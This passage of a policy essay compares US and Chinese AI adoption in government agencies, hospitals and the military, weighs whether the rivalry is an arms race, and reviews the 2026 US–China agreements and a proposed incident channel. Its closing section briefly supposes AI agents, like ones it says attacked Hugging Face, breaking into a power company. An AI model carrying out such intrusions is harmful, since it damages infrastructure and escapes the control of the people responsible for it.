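American civilian agencies have been more cautious. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary obstacles. But it required testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets benefits. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using those systems, though their own AI officers could grant waivers.

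Agencies also have to publish an inventory of their AI projects each year, though the Defense Department is exempt. GAO compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that the number of projects rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while the number using generative AI rose from 32 to 282. This growth came before the 2025 instructions, so they can't have caused it. An entry may be a system that thousands of people rely on or a small trial that is no longer in use. Suppliers have since made access very cheap. In August 2025, OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT for $1.

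AI is available in most civilian agencies, and many use it for some of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement still looks right for these agencies. The administration often talks about beating China, but a benefits office has no Chinese competitor, and its mistakes harm Americans who can complain to Congress.

### China's plan to put AI everywhere

The Chinese government has been more explicit about AI adoption. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030.

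With its target of 70 percent AI penetration, China is treating diffusion as something a state can schedule. Ding, who worries that rivalry makes governments neglect diffusion, might welcome this. But the plan doesn't define penetration precisely. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could reach 70 percent without any factory or hospital changing how it works. Meeting the plan's targets would not by itself show that AI was effective.

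Many Chinese local governments installed DeepSeek's powerful, freely downloadable model within weeks of its release in January 2025. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees" and claimed that they cut the time for checking documents by 90 percent. Local officials have a strong reason to report success to Beijing, so that figure may be inflated. On this evidence, AI in local government counts as available, with some use.

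Hospitals are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. By early March 2025, at least 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models, some of them to help with diagnosis. Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and colleagues warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that adoption might be too fast to be safe, because the model can produce plausible but wrong answers. Health insurance officials in Hunan province told providers not to let AI write prescriptions automatically.

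These hospitals' rapid adoption of DeepSeek is the best evidence of a haphazard rush to use AI in civilian life, and it began before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. National pride in DeepSeek may have encouraged it. But the model was also free, good and easy to run on a hospital's own computers, so hospitals might have tried it without any rivalry with America.

### What Chinese military records reveal

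The Chinese army publishes many of its unclassified contracts. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies were the leading suppliers, but universities and newer private companies also won many contracts. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported Chinese researchers' claim that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours.

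These records show that the army wants AI and is paying for it. They leave out secret programs, so they probably understate the effort. But a contract isn't evidence that a unit has received the software or can use it. The researchers were testing simulated situations, and an assessment that takes 48 seconds is of little use if it is wrong.

Chinese officers have expressed similar doubts. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, reviewed 64 articles by Chinese officers and defense experts for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of them worried that their army lacked good data, that it couldn't test AI realistically, and that an enemy could deceive the systems or cut their communications. Some feared that commanders would trust AI too much, or that it would escalate a crisis. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data for training AI. Hegseth, by contrast,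 boasts in his memo of data from two decades of American operations that no other military can match.

The articles date from 2022 and earlier, and China's leaders may not share the concerns they raise. But American officials who justify haste by assuming that the Chinese army is rushing ahead should take the articles seriously. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. That comparison is strongest if China would keep going and its systems would work.

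### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that build up their weapons unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. To see whether AI fit that definition, Scharre looked at spending. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He thought countries were competing to adopt a general-purpose technology, which was more like their earlier adoption of computers than a battleship race.

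For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 percent of a budget of about $1 trillion. The roughly $50 billion that Hegseth wants for mass-produced autonomous systems would be about 3 percent of the $1.5 trillion that President Trump proposed for 2027. Such a nearly fourfold increase in a year would look much more like an arms race.

However, this is only a request, and not all spending on autonomous systems is spending on AI, since much of a drone's cost is its engine, body and explosives. An arms race also needs two countries, and China's official defense budget has grown at a fast but steady rate of about 7 percent a year since 2023, with no public figure for AI. Scharre's description still fits the evidence better, although the American requests are moving away from it.

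The programs are at very different stages:

| Program | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Announced, partly carried out | Evidence that units have redesigned their work |
| GenAI.mil | Used | An independent measure of time saved |
| AI in the Iran operations | Used | The share of targets that were wrong |
| AI in US civilian agencies | Available, used in places | Hours of use and effects on services |
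| China's AI Plus plan | Announced | A clear definition of penetration |
| DeepSeek in Chinese offices and hospitals | Available, with some use | Independent tests of the results |
| AI in the Chinese military | Announced and on order | Evidence of use by ordinary units |

Only Maven comes close to the grade of effective, and the evidence for it is mostly about speed.

Scharre still worried that countries could cut corners on safety because they feared falling behind, whether or not the competition met the definition of an arms race. The Pentagon's vacant safety posts and its smaller testing office are the kind of shortcut he had in mind.

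### Agreements to hold back

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. It required little of either country, since neither was known to want an AI that could launch missiles, and neither can inspect the other's systems. It also doesn't cover computers that advise human decision-makers, such as those that produced NORAD's false alarms.

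The agreements of September 2026 are broader, but they too have only been announced. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, and because it is aimed at companies that build AI, it does little to restrain military commanders who use it. A few days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

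In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Superintelligence Office without changing its mission, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. They had held one earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Reuters reported that Beijing welcomed the American term "super intelligence", though China's own statement called the talks an AI dialogue.

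An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to say it had not ordered the attack and to share what it knew about stopping the agents. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe Washington, which would be easier if the two sides had already used the channel for smaller incidents.
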